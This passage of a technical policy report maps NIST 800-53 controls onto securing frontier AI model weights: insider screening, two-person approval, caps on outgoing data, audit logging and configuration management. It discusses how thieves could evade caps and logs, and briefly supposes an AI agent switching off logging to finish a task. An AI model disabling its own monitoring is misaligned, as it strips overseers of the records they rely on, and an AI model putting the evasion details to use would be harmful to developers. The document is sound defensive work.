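RAND sets a shorter interval for weaker attackers, with extensive screening every six months at SL3 for people with access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues rely more on intensive monitoring between checks. That may well catch more than a repeated questionnaire, but a developer could combine the two.

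Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether developers will need the government's help. RAND estimated that a crime syndicate or similar group would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding through bribery or persuasion against an arbitrary target, and that the most capable states would have a chance above 80 percent. It gave those states the same odds of getting their own candidate hired.

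Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that a foreign employee's access to a model can also raise export-control questions, even if the model itself isn't controlled. It opposes barring foreign staff and recommends technology control plans, which firms in other industries have long used to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology.

Screening misses some people, and others change after they pass it, so a developer also needs the insider threat program in PM-12, which no baseline includes. PM-12 requires a team drawn from several disciplines. NIST recommends combining technical records with human resources records, since disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues often precedes an insider crime. It also recommends involving lawyers, because such monitoring intrudes on privacy. RAND cites a Defense Department study of cases where employees were convicted of taking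 data. In almost 40 percent of them, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The program has to be able to act when someone reports such behavior. AC-2(13), in the moderate and high baselines, requires the organization to disable an account within a set time of discovering that its user poses a significant risk.

### Two-person approval

If screening misses some malicious insiders, the developer can still keep any one of them from acting alone. Dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires two authorized people to approve an action before the system carries it out. The catalog includes it, but the high baseline of release 5.2.0 does not. SP 800-53B selects AC-3 without any enhancements, and myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party list of the 370 high entries, also shows none, with AC-4 directly after AC-3. Separation of duties (AC-5) is not a substitute, because a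 person whose duty is to copy weights can still copy them alone.

Elsewhere, NIST does call for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations. This is requirement 3.1.1e of SP 800-172, NIST's enhanced security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information (The Art of Service, *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*).

AC-3(2) leaves a blank for the list of actions that need two people. Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to define these actions, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models or their keys, and require at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on weights. The system can enforce the two-person rule through an approval workflow or by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. A developer might fill the blank with "copying or exporting full weights, releasing their decryption keys, raising an output cap, changing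 the weight interface, and adding anyone to a group with access to weights".

In the earlier example of 20 people and a 1 percent chance each, the probability that at least two give in is about 1.7 percent, compared with 18 percent for at least one. The real gain is probably smaller, because a capable attacker would recruit a pair or trick an honest colleague into approving. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. RAND adds that nobody should be able to get around the second approval, whether by using a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly.

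### An access matrix

The matrix below applies these rules to a developer that uses all three of RAND's interfaces. "Other code" means anything beyond the reviewed functions.

| Role | Query the model | Fine-tune through reviewed functions | Run other code on the weights | Write checkpoints | Copy full weights | Change the interface or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
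| Researcher | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Researcher with output quota (at most 100) | Yes | Yes | Capped output | No | No | No |
| Researcher with isolated-room access (at most 50) | Yes | Yes | In the room | In the room | No | No |
| Weight custodian (at most 20) | Yes | No | No | No | With a second custodian and an executive | No |
| Interface engineer | Yes | No | No | No | No | Interface, with a second person |
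| Access administrator | Yes | No | No | No | No | Permissions, with a second person |
| Training job | No | No | Approved code | Own run only | No | No |
| Serving process | Yes | No | Approved code | No | No | No |
| AI agent | Yes | If its task requires it | No | No | No | No |
| Machine administrator or emergency account | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Custodians can start a copy but can't change permissions, so they can't remove the need for a second approver. An access administrator can't become a custodian without a colleague's agreement. The serving process loads only copies that the custodians approved when they set up the site.

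The last row is the hardest to enforce. Machine administrators restart, repair and update computers, and they don't need the weights for any of that. But someone with full control of an ordinary serving machine can read its memory and disks, regardless of the permissions in the matrix. Unless the hardware prevents this, the developer has to count administrators among the 20 people who can copy the weights, along with any employees of a rented data center who have the same control.

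## Limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold weights

Anyone who can read the weights, whether an administrator, a bribed researcher or an intruder with a stolen account, still has to move them out. The weights are a very large file, while most of the data that legitimately leaves the same machines, such as answers to users and results of experiments, is small. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves, so that stealing the weights takes months or years. The high baseline includes controls that can be used to build such a limit, but doesn't require one.

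### Boundaries and flows in the high baseline

Boundary protection (SC-7) is in all three baselines. The organization must monitor and control communications at the system's external connections and at key internal ones. It must put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks and connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces such as gateways and firewalls. A developer would put the web servers that receive customers' requests on one subnetwork and the machines that run the model on another.

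The high baseline includes seven enhancements to SC-7. Five are also in the moderate baseline, including SC-7(3), which limits the number of external connections, SC-7(5), which blocks all traffic that the organization hasn't specifically allowed, and SC-7(8), which sends chosen outgoing traffic through authenticated proxy servers. Only the high baseline includes the other two, SC-7(18) and SC-7(21). Under SC-7(18), fail secure, the failure of a boundary device must not leave the system unsecure, so a broken firewall should stop traffic instead of letting everything through.

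SC-7(21), isolation of system components, lets the organization specify which components to isolate and which business functions they support. A developer could write "all machines that store or load model weights" and "training, research and serving", but it could also name only its payroll servers, which would leave the weights uncovered. The strength of the isolation also varies, because NIST accepts physically separate networks but also virtualization and encryption with separate keys, which may leave the isolated machines sharing hardware with other systems.

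Information flow enforcement (AC-4), in the moderate and high baselines, governs where information may travel, as opposed to who may see it. The organization writes its own flow policies. For outgoing data, a developer might write: "No full or partial copy of the weights leaves the isolated machines without the approval of two custodians, and all other output leaves through one monitored interface." The high baseline adds AC-4(4), which requires the organization to prevent encrypted traffic from bypassing the flow controls, for example by decrypting or blocking it. A thief would probably encrypt the weights before sending them, to get them past any filter designed to detect them.

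No baseline includes AC-4(7), one-way flow mechanisms, although it suits training well. Training data is large but only has to travel inward, so a one-way link can carry it at full speed without giving a thief a way to send the weights out.

A developer could meet all these requirements and still have a fast, approved connection between its weight store and another data center. The controls determine which connections may exist and what may travel over them, but they don't limit how much data can be sent.

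### The missing enhancement

SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration, is the enhancement that deals most directly with theft. It requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests as often as the organization chooses. As of release 5.2.0, none of NIST's three baselines includes it. They also omit SC-7(9), which restricts threatening outgoing traffic, and SI-4(18), which covers analysis of outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration. The high baseline does include SI-4(4), which requires a developer to monitor outgoing traffic, but the baseline does not require the developer to test whether someone could get the weights out.

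SC-7(10) does appear in the high baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, according to ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* and Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*. FedRAMP has its own version of NIST's baseline. RAND calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High at SL4, so a developer at that level would need SC-7(10). Agencies can also add the control themselves. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2024) adds both SC-7(10) and SC-7(9).

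A security plan that adds SC-7(10) still needs a method for meeting it. NIST suggests techniques such as looking for malware that contacts its operator, comparing traffic with its usual volume, searching for data hidden inside other data, and running data loss prevention software. Most of these work only if the defender recognizes the theft, and a skilled thief will try to make it look like ordinary work. A cap on outgoing data limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

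### Size divided by rate

The arithmetic is simple:

time to steal the weights = effective size ÷ outgoing rate

The effective size of a model's weights is the amount of data a thief must take to end up with a useful model. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 0.5 TB, or 4,000 gigabits. A data center connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer all of it in 40 seconds, so an alarm would probably come too late to stop the theft.

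For the capped research server described earlier, RAND suggests limiting each of the 50 accounts to 1 GB of output a month. RAND also warns that a thief may need only part of the weights, perhaps 25 percent. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide their weights into groups and use only some of the groups for each token, so a stolen portion could still have dangerous abilities.

| Outgoing rate | Whole model (0.5 TB) | Useful quarter (0.125 TB) |
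|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One account, 1 GB a month | 42 years | 10 years |
| All 50 accounts, 50 GB a month | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| Whole server, 400 KB an hour | 143 years | 36 years |

The quota works well against one bribed researcher but much less well against an intruder who takes over the login system and uses all 50 accounts, which seems the likelier plan for a capable state. That theft would still take two and a half months instead of 10 seconds, giving the developer far more time to notice. But an intruder who stays hidden that long, as advanced persistent threats often do, gets a useful model.

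RAND's figures also conflict with each other. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 5 GB for this model. An account with a 1 GB monthly quota can send out 12 GB a year, so 50 accounts can send out 600 GB, or 120 percent of the model's size. To keep 50 accounts within 1 percent, the developer would have to cut each quota to about 8 MB a month. That is plenty for written findings, but at 20 KB per token it covers one layer's values for only about 400 tokens.

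A second mismatch concerns how fast people read. RAND justifies a low cap partly by noting that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits per second. But 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes a second, or 890 bits, nearly nine times as much. RAND may have confused bits with bytes, since 100 bytes a second comes to 360 KB an hour. Yet the figure in bits is closer to real reading speed, as 100 bits hold about 12 letters of plain text. The developer can avoid the problem by starting from the theft it wants to prevent:

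maximum rate = effective size ÷ shortest acceptable time

If stealing 0.125 TB must take at least two years, total output can't exceed about 2 KB a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem.

### RAND's limits and the weight enclave

An intruder who controls the server can switch off a quota enforced by software on it. At SL4, RAND therefore sets the limit in hardware, for example by using cables with limited bandwidth, and applies it to every continuous connection out of the protected machines, including those for backups, logs and administration. Any of these could otherwise carry the weights out. The table applies each limit to the 0.5 TB model.

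| Source and level | Limit on outgoing data | What it covers | Allowance per year | Time to take 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Less than 1% of the weights a year | The capped research interface | 5 GB | 100 years |
| RAND, SL4 | About 5% of the weights a year | All continuous connections | 25 GB | 20 years |
| RAND, SL5 | 50 GB a month | Everything leaving the isolated network, including drives and paper | 600 GB | 10 months |
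| Thiergart and colleagues | No number given | Network traffic leaving a weight enclave | – | – |

The SL5 limit looks weaker than the others and is loose for a model of this size. However, SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the 5 percent cap should still apply to network connections. Several people must also review and approve anything taken out of the isolated network, which RAND expects to happen rarely. RAND's one exception to the 50 GB limit allows the weights to leave inside a tamper-resistant device built to run the model without releasing them, because the developer has to get the model into service. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

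Thiergart and colleagues build their design from controls in the catalog. The developer's network for sensitive work has no connection to outside networks, although it may join several sites through encrypted links. Within this network, the developer uses SC-7(21) to isolate the weight enclaves. Under SC-7(10), hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each enclave for the rest of the network. A thief would have to get the weights past that limit before trying to cross the network's outer boundary.

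The design also reduces how much data needs to leave. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model go inside the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count against the cap. The enclave can summarize other results before sending them out. For instance, it can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

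Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to set the rate according to the size of the model and the expected attacker, and list the threshold as an open question. RAND likewise says its 5 percent figure needs more research. Leaving the rate open is reasonable for a general standard, but it means that a developer who says only "we have a bandwidth cap" has left out information an outsider needs: the rate, the assumed effective size, and whether any connection bypasses the cap.

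RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to normal work. Both views may be right about different systems, because a cap suits a research cluster that produces short reports much better than it suits a public chatbot.

### Where a cap stops working

A busy public service sends out too much text for a strict cap. RAND's SL4 allowance of 25 GB a year averages about 800 bytes a second, or 200 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, which is enough for a handful of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a site produces a million tokens a second. Its connections must then carry 4 MB a second, and at that rate 0.5 TB could leave in 35 hours.

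The developer can divide the cap among machines. If a thousand serving groups share the traffic, and hardware limits each one to 4 KB a second, a thief who controls one group needs four years to copy the weights. But a thief who exploits the same flaw in every group can take a different part of the weights from each, which brings the time back down to 35 hours.

Limits on customers have a similar weakness, because a thief can use many logins. RAND proposes a cap on each login and estimates that even at 100 tokens a second, taking all the weights would probably require months. By this report's calculation, it would take about 40 years with one login but only two weeks with a thousand. RAND's SL4 adds specialized hardware that can pass requests and answers but can't run arbitrary code, which would force a thief to disguise the weights as answers. A cap that allows normal service can't stop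 customers from using the answers to train an imitation of the model (distillation).

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no publicly accessible components on their network. Their main case is a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A company that sells access to the same model would need another arrangement for the copies that serve customers.

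Training across several sites conflicts even more directly with a cap. In a common method, each site works on different data and the sites exchange gradients, which contain one number for every weight. With a trillion weights and 16 bits per number, one uncompressed exchange is 2 TB. That would use up 80 years of a 25 GB annual allowance, and a training run needs many exchanges.

Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to one facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. One speculative alternative is to limit cross-site training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, and to carry the gradients between sites once a day. They also leave open whether several encryption devices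 in series could make a long-distance link safe enough. If so, a developer could perhaps treat two sites as one enclave, but the link would have to be as secure as the enclave itself.

Compression weakens a cap even if the network doesn't change. A developer that bases its 5 percent limit on the 2 TB, 16-bit file allows 100 GB to leave each year, so a thief who compresses the model to 4 bits and takes only the useful quarter needs 15 months. If the developer had based the limit on the 4-bit size, the theft would take five years. RAND recommends assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, and preferably even smaller, because researchers will probably find further savings. The developer should recalculate the cap whenever compression improves.

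Smaller models are the hardest to protect this way, because the method depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 5 GB at 4 bits each. One researcher could remove it in five months on RAND's quota, and 50 accounts could do so in three days. Limiting output to 1 percent of the weights' size a year would leave the whole research staff 50 MB. RAND warns that rate limiting may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls where this size difference is absent. The developer of such a model has to rely on keeping people and programs from reading the weights.

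## Logging access to weights across a training cluster

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights, but this helps only if the developer notices the theft before it finishes. That requires records of who and what accessed the weights. The audit and accountability (AU) family covers how to make, keep and review those records, but the developer chooses which events to log. A company could satisfy the whole family by carefully recording logins and password changes, without recording that a checkpoint was copied.

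### Choosing the events

Under AU-2 (event logging), the organization identifies the types of event its system can log and consults the people who will use the records. It then selects the types to log, explains why they would be enough to investigate an incident afterward, and reviews the selection at a set frequency. NIST gives the example of a system that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances because it may slow the system down. Limiting logging this way is reasonable for ordinary files, but for weight files it would leave an investigator without the most useful record.

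A list for weights might look like this:

| Event | Where to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint read or write | Storage servers | A job reading another run's files, or far more than it needs |
| Release of a decryption key | Key server | A machine unlocking weights with no job scheduled on it |
| Copy of all or part of the weights | Storage servers and approval system | A copy that nobody approved |
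| Launch of a job that mounts weights (makes the files available to a program) | Scheduler | The person behind the job and the code it runs |
| Change to a weight interface, output cap or permission | Code repository and access system | Someone widening the exit before using it |
| Unusual outgoing volume | Network devices at the boundary | A theft in progress |
| Change to logging, or its failure | Every component and the log server | Someone preparing to hide a later event |

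At SL1, RAND calls only for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the developer records every sensitive interaction, including changes to any code or configuration file that affects security. It must also either prevent untracked copies of the weights or search its network for them regularly. The search matters because a log on the central store records the first copy a researcher makes, but not later copies of that copy.

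AU-12 (audit record generation) also leaves a blank for the components that must produce records. NIST notes that organizations typically apply auditing controls to components with auditing capabilities, not necessarily to every user-level component. A developer could therefore name only its login servers. To protect weights, the list should include the storage servers, key server, scheduler, boundary devices and every machine that loads weights.

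### How much data the logs produce

Suppose a cluster has 12,500 hosts (the computers that contain the accelerators), each host logs 200 events a second, and each record takes 500 bytes:

12,500 × 200 × 500 bytes = 1.25 GB a second, or about 108 TB a day

Now suppose each host opens weight files 100 times a day and logs only those events:

12,500 × 100 × 500 bytes = 625 MB a day

The full stream comes to about 39,000 TB a year, compared with 228 GB for weight-file records alone. These rates are illustrative, and a research cluster running many small jobs may open weight files far more often, but even 100 times as many opens would produce only 62.5 GB a day. Restricting the rule to weight files therefore removes most of the performance argument against logging every file access. The developer should log every access to those files, without sampling, and reduce log volume elsewhere.

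The rest of the stream includes records of program starts and network connections, which can show how an intruder got in, so a developer might keep them for a week (756 TB) and then delete most of them. AU-12(3), which is in the high baseline, lets authorized people change, within a set time, what a component logs, so they can record more detail on a suspicious host.

An intruder can disguise weights as log records, so logs sent to a server outside the weight enclave count against the cap on outgoing data. At 1.25 GB a second, the full log stream could carry out a 0.5 TB model in under seven minutes. The weight-file log stream would take 800 days, but its 228 GB a year is nine times RAND's SL4 allowance of 25 GB for that model. The simplest fix is to keep the log server inside the enclave and let only alerts and short summaries leave.

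### What a record should contain

AU-3 requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. AU-3(1), in the moderate and high baselines, adds whatever further information the organization specifies. An invented record of a training host resuming from a checkpoint might read:

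| Field | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Checkpoint read | AU-3 |
| Time | 2026-11-14 03:12:07.418 UTC | AU-3 |
| Location | Storage server 04 | AU-3 |
| Source | Host 07113, job 882140 | AU-3 |
| Outcome | Allowed | AU-3 |
| Account | Training service, run A | AU-3 |
| File | Run A, step 410,000, piece 07113 | AU-3 |
| Person who submitted the job | Employee 20417 | AU-3(1) |
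| Data sent | 800 MB | AU-3(1) |
| Key release | 55102 | AU-3(1) |
| Access rule applied | Resume own run | AU-3(1) |
| Record number | 48,210,377 | AU-3(1) |

Investigators rely heavily on the lower five fields. Only the amount of data sent distinguishes a program that reads a file's header from one that copies the whole file. Investigators can use the key release number to find the key server's own record, which an intruder on the storage server can't alter.

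Different programs often describe the same event in different ways, which makes their records hard to combine. Release 5.2.0 added an enhancement, SA-15(13), to address this. It requires a system's developer to log chosen event types in a secure format, at a level of detail the organization sets, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *SA-15(13) Logging Syntax*. The text leaves the format to the organization, although NIST describes the enhancement as defining one. Neither SA-15(13) nor AU-12(2), which requires a standardized format for the combined audit trail, is in the high baseline.

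An AI developer often writes its own scheduler and checkpoint software, so it can require its engineers to use a single log format. It can require the same format in contracts with storage suppliers. A format with fixed fields and no free text also leaves a thief less room to hide weights in the log.

### Clocks, storage and retention

The high baseline includes AU-12(1), which requires the organization to combine records from components it selects into one audit trail, with times that match to within a tolerance it sets. An investigator needs this trail to follow a theft from the scheduler to the key server to the storage server. AU-8 requires each record to carry a time stamp of a set precision, but SC-45, which requires the system's clocks to be synchronized, is not in any baseline.

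A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without correction, it is 12 seconds ahead, enough for a key release, a checkpoint read and a transfer to appear in the wrong order in the logs. A developer should add SC-45 and choose a tolerance shorter than the usual delay between releasing a key and reading the file.

AU-4 requires enough storage for the retention period, and AU-11 lets the organization set that period, which should be long for logs that protect weights. If the cap on outgoing data makes a theft take at least two years, the developer should keep weight-access and outgoing-volume records for longer than that. Otherwise, it will delete the records of the theft's beginning before the theft is complete. At 228 GB a year, storage cost is not an obstacle.

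When logging fails, AU-5 requires an alert within a set time and any further actions the organization chooses. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records and stopping logging among the possible actions, and an organization may decide to take none. If new events overwrite the oldest records, an intruder can flood the log with harmless events until the incriminating ones are gone. The high baseline adds a warning when storage is filling up, AU-5(1), and real-time alerts for chosen failures, AU-5(2). It omits AU-5(4), which requires a full or partial shutdown, or limited operation, when logging fails.

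Stopping a whole training run because one host's log failed would be expensive and would give a saboteur an easy way to halt it. The developer could instead use a limited version of AU-5(4), in which the key server refuses new keys to any host that has stopped logging. Jobs already running could continue, but nobody could open another encrypted checkpoint on that host without leaving a record.

### Protecting the logs

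An intruder with administrator rights on a host can delete that host's records, so the records have to leave the host quickly. AU-9 requires the organization to protect audit records from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to send an alert when it detects any of these. At the high baseline, AU-9(2) adds a requirement to store the records on a physically different system or component, but the organization chooses how often to send them there. A nightly transfer would give an intruder most of a day to delete them. The developer should send each record of an event involving the weights within seconds.

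AU-9(3), also in the high baseline, requires cryptography to protect the records' integrity. In one common design, each record includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the record before it, and the log server signs the latest hash at intervals. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The mismatch reveals the tampering but doesn't prevent it, and the design may not reveal that someone deleted the newest records before the server signed them. AU-9(4) limits the management of logging to a subset of privileged users. A developer can use this control to keep the cluster's administrators off the log server.

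As early as SL2, RAND goes beyond the high baseline by asking for sensitive interactions to be logged in a system that accepts new records but allows no edits. The nearest NIST enhancement is AU-9(1), write-once media, which no baseline includes. AU-9(1) is stricter than RAND's requirement in one respect, since NIST doesn't count drives or tapes with a write-protect switch as write-once. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to protect the monitoring logs, as it does for output limits.

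A one-way link, which AC-4(7) covers, is a natural way to protect the logs. The link can be a fiber-optic cable with only a transmitter at the cluster's end and only a receiver at the log server's end. An intruder on the cluster then can't log in to the server to delete records, and an intruder on the server can't use the link to reach the cluster. But the link carries data out of machines that hold weights, so it needs the same cap as any other outbound connection. The log server also can't request missing records, so each host should number its records and perhaps send them twice.

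AU-10 (non-repudiation), which only the high baseline includes, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a program acting for one, performed certain actions. The organization chooses the actions, which for weights might include approving a copy, releasing a key and changing a weight interface. A custodian could sign each approval with a hardware security key, and so couldn't later blame an administrator for it. The signature shows whose key approved the copy, but not whether the key's owner understood the request or acted under threat.

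The logs also need to be kept confidential, because a thief could use them to find every checkpoint and learn who can open it. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) lists least-privileged, just-in-time access to log data as an optional measure, but frontier AI developers should treat it as required.

### What host logs miss

Ordinary logging software runs on the host and records the requests that programs make to the operating system. But training clusters get much of their speed by bypassing the operating system.

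Data normally travels from storage through a host's main memory to the accelerator, but some systems, such as Nvidia's GPUDirect Storage, send it straight from a drive or network card into accelerator memory. The program still usually opens the file through the operating system, so the log shows that it opened the checkpoint. However, a tool that counts ordinary read requests, or inspects data passing through main memory, can miss the transfer and report that the program read little or nothing. Storage servers can record how much of each file they send to each host. When weights are cached on a host's own disk, no storage server is involved in the read, and the key release may be the only independent record.

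Remote direct memory access (RDMA) is harder to log. It lets one machine's network card read another machine's memory without involving the second machine's operating system in each transfer. Training software relies on it to exchange gradients and pieces of the model. The operating system can record the setup, when a program makes a region of memory available and passes its access key to another machine, but the reads that follow leave no entry in the log of the machine that holds the data. An intruder who obtained such a key could copy weights out of a running job without opening a checkpoint, so the file-access log would look normal.

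Counters on network cards and switches record how much data moved, but not whose data it was or why it moved. They help little inside the cluster, where a 0.5 TB theft would barely stand out from the gradient traffic. It is more useful for the developer to restrict RDMA connections to hosts in the same job, log each connection's setup, and monitor volume at the enclave's boundary, where normal traffic is small.

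If the scheduler runs everyone's jobs under one service account, the storage log records that account opening every checkpoint but doesn't identify the person who submitted the job. Linux, the usual operating system on such clusters, can attach a person's original login to later events, but a job started by a background service may have no such login. Records that name only the service account still satisfy AU-3, since NIST accepts process identifiers. The high baseline doesn't include AC-2(9), which restricts shared accounts.

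The developer can trace access to individuals by having the scheduler issue each job a signed token that names the person who submitted it, and having the storage and key servers copy that name into their logs. Staff sometimes open a command line inside a running job. The developer has to log that as a separate event, or its logs will attribute one person's actions to another.

### Reviewing the records

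AU-6 requires the organization to review its records, at a frequency it chooses, for activity it defines as inappropriate or unusual. The high baseline includes four enhancements. AU-6(1) integrates the review with other processes such as incident response, and AU-6(3) correlates separate collections of records. AU-6(5) combines the logs with other data, such as monitoring information or vulnerability scans. AU-6(6) adds physical access records, which could show that someone used a console in a locked room while the account's owner was elsewhere. AU-6(9), which adds nontechnical records such as policy violations, is outside the baseline, although an insider threat program would need it.

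System monitoring (SI-4) covers detecting attacks as they happen. All three baselines include it, and the high baseline includes eight of its enhancements. Among them are automated tools for near-real-time analysis (SI-4(2)), visibility into encrypted traffic (SI-4(10)), and extra monitoring of privileged users (SI-4(20)). The last suits machine administrators who can read a host's memory regardless of the access list. The high baseline omits the enhancements for analyzing traffic for anomalies (SI-4(11)) and building profiles of normal traffic and events (SI-4(13)).

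RAND is more specific about what to look for. At SL3, automated detection covers jumps in throughput, changed traffic patterns, long connections and large outputs that people can't read. Staff also review samples of inputs and outputs. For queries to a model, RAND recommends aggregating each user's behavior across sessions, and all users' behavior over a period, so that a thief can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work. The same method would suit checkpoint reads. At SL4, RAND adds comprehensive anomaly detection over the logs.

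| Measure | Level | In the high baseline | Nearest additions outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that nobody can edit | SL2 | Separate storage, AU-9(2), and cryptographic integrity, AU-9(3) | Write-once media, AU-9(1) |
| Sampled manual review | SL3 | AU-6, at any frequency | Full-text analysis of privileged commands, AU-6(8) |
| Hardware protection of logs | SL4 | Separate storage, AU-9(2), over any connection | AU-9(1) and one-way links, AC-4(7) |
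| Anomaly detection over all logs | SL4 | AU-6(5), SI-4(2) and SI-4(4) | SI-4(11), SI-4(13) and covert exfiltration, SI-4(18) |

A strict form of anomaly detection checks each data flow against a list of known patterns and raises an alert if none match. It suits training and serving much better than research, where new experiments often look unusual. Each pattern also needs its own data limit, in case a thief imitates it.

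Even good detection may come too late, because the developer can't recall weights that have left its systems. At SL3, RAND therefore also recommends holding sensitive actions until security staff have reviewed them, which may cause a significant delay.

### Signs that logging has failed

A host that sends no records may be idle, broken or under an intruder's control. Record numbers expose missing entries in the middle of a stream, but not a stream that has stopped. Each host can send a short signal every ten minutes, which at 500 bytes adds 900 MB a day across the cluster, and the log server can raise an alert when one fails to arrive. It should do so whether the cause is a full disk, an administrator or an AI agent that turned logging off to finish a task. Comparing sources can also reveal missing records. If the key server released 1,000 keys but the storage servers recorded only 990 of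 the matching reads, someone should investigate the other ten.

Clock drift can make an effect appear in the logs before its cause. If a checkpoint read appears to precede the release of its key, a clock may be wrong, or the program may have got the key somewhere else. The developer can rule out clock drift only if it also logs each host's clock error.

Ignored alerts are harder to spot because the logging works. In the cluster above, hosts open weight files 1.25 million times a day. If software matches 99.99 percent of those events to a scheduled job, 125 remain unmatched. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than ten hours, so one analyst can't finish in a working day and will probably start closing them unread. The developer can track how many alerts staff close within seconds and how long the others wait for review.

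Planted events give a more direct measure. SI-4(9) covers testing of monitoring tools, but no baseline includes it. RAND suggests a decoy at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that decoys catch real attackers, but a developer can still have a tester open the fake file outside working hours and time the response to learn how long a real thief would have.

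## Controlling changes to machine learning software

Access rules and logs protect weights only if each machine runs the programs the developer approved. Someone who alters the code of an approved training job gets that job's access to the weights, and the storage log records an ordinary read. The configuration management (CM) family covers how an organization chooses and changes the software and settings on its systems. As of release 5.2.0, the high baseline includes 32 of the family's 56 entries. This section also covers two entries from the system and information integrity (SI) family: SI-7(15), on authenticating code, and SI-2, on repairing flaws.

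### Who approves a change

CM-2 requires a baseline configuration, which NIST describes as a documented, formally reviewed specification that serves as the basis for future builds and changes (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 CM-2*). The term is unrelated to the high baseline. For a training machine, the baseline configuration would list the versions of the accelerator driver, the compiler, the framework (the library in which researchers write models, such as PyTorch) and the kernels. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices.

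The organization must update the baseline configuration whenever it installs or upgrades a component. If drivers, compilers and frameworks change weekly, the cluster needs a new one every week, which is practical only if software generates it. CM-2(3), in the moderate and high baselines, requires the organization to keep earlier versions so it can return to them.

Under CM-3, the organization decides which types of change to control, reviews each one for its effect on security, and records the decision. An organization that controls "operating system updates" but not GPU kernels leaves out code that reads the weights directly. CM-3 also requires a group to oversee changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* repeats NIST's suggestion that system developers join this group for new systems and major upgrades. Monthly meetings would delay weekly releases, but the organization may instead have the group meet whenever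 a specified type of change comes up.

CM-3(1), which only the high baseline includes, requires automated tools to notify the approvers, flag overdue proposals and block a change until it is approved. Ordinary code-review software can do this. CM-4 requires the organization to analyze each change's security effects before making it. The high baseline adds CM-4(1), which requires the organization to do that analysis in a separate test environment and look for "intentional malice" as well as mistakes.

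CM-5 restricts who may make changes, and CM-5(1) requires automated enforcement and logging of those restrictions. The high baseline omits CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize a change. RAND requires two approvers for sensitive code from SL3 up. The baseline also omits CM-5(6), which limits who may change software libraries. This is a serious gap on a cluster where many jobs load the same shared library, because anyone who can edit that library can run code in all of them. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* adds one enhancement to the NIST baseline, CM-5(5), which limits privileges to change production systems.

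### Settings, allowlists, inventory and signatures

CM-6 requires the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its work. On a machine that holds weights, those settings should disable debugging tools that can read accelerator memory. Engineers will want these tools back when a training run fails, and CM-6 allows such exceptions if the organization documents and approves them. The high baseline adds CM-6(2), which requires the organization to respond to unauthorized changes but lets it choose the response.

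CM-7(5), in the moderate and high baselines, requires an allowlist, so the system runs only approved programs. The protection depends on how finely the organization defines a program. NIST's discussion of the control mentions scripts, drivers, libraries and application modules as possible levels of detail, but doesn't require any of them.

CM-8 requires an inventory of the system's components, again at a level of detail the organization chooses. A single entry such as "training image, version 212" may cover hundreds of software packages. When someone discloses a flaw in one of them, the developer needs a package-level inventory to find the affected machines. The high baseline also requires the developer to maintain the inventory with automated tools, under CM-8(2), and to record who is responsible for each component, under CM-8(4).

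SI-7(15), which only the high baseline includes, requires organizations to authenticate chosen software cryptographically before installing it, usually by checking a digital signature. CM-14 bars the installation of unsigned components. No NIST baseline includes CM-14, but the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) adds it.

Thiergart and colleagues have the accelerators in a weight enclave verify the signatures of all code before running it, down to the individual operations that make up a job. They do this because a check at installation doesn't catch a program that someone alters afterward, or one that arrives without an installer.

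### Code that gets past an allowlist

Most machine learning code is in Python, and a program called an interpreter runs it. If the allowlist includes the interpreter, the system will run any Python script, including one written by a thief. Notebooks have the same problem. A notebook is a document in which a researcher writes and runs code a few lines at a time, looking at each result before writing more, so nobody can approve the code in advance. RAND cites an attack in which shared notebooks on Google Colab contained malicious code that could give an attacker access to the victim's Google Drive.

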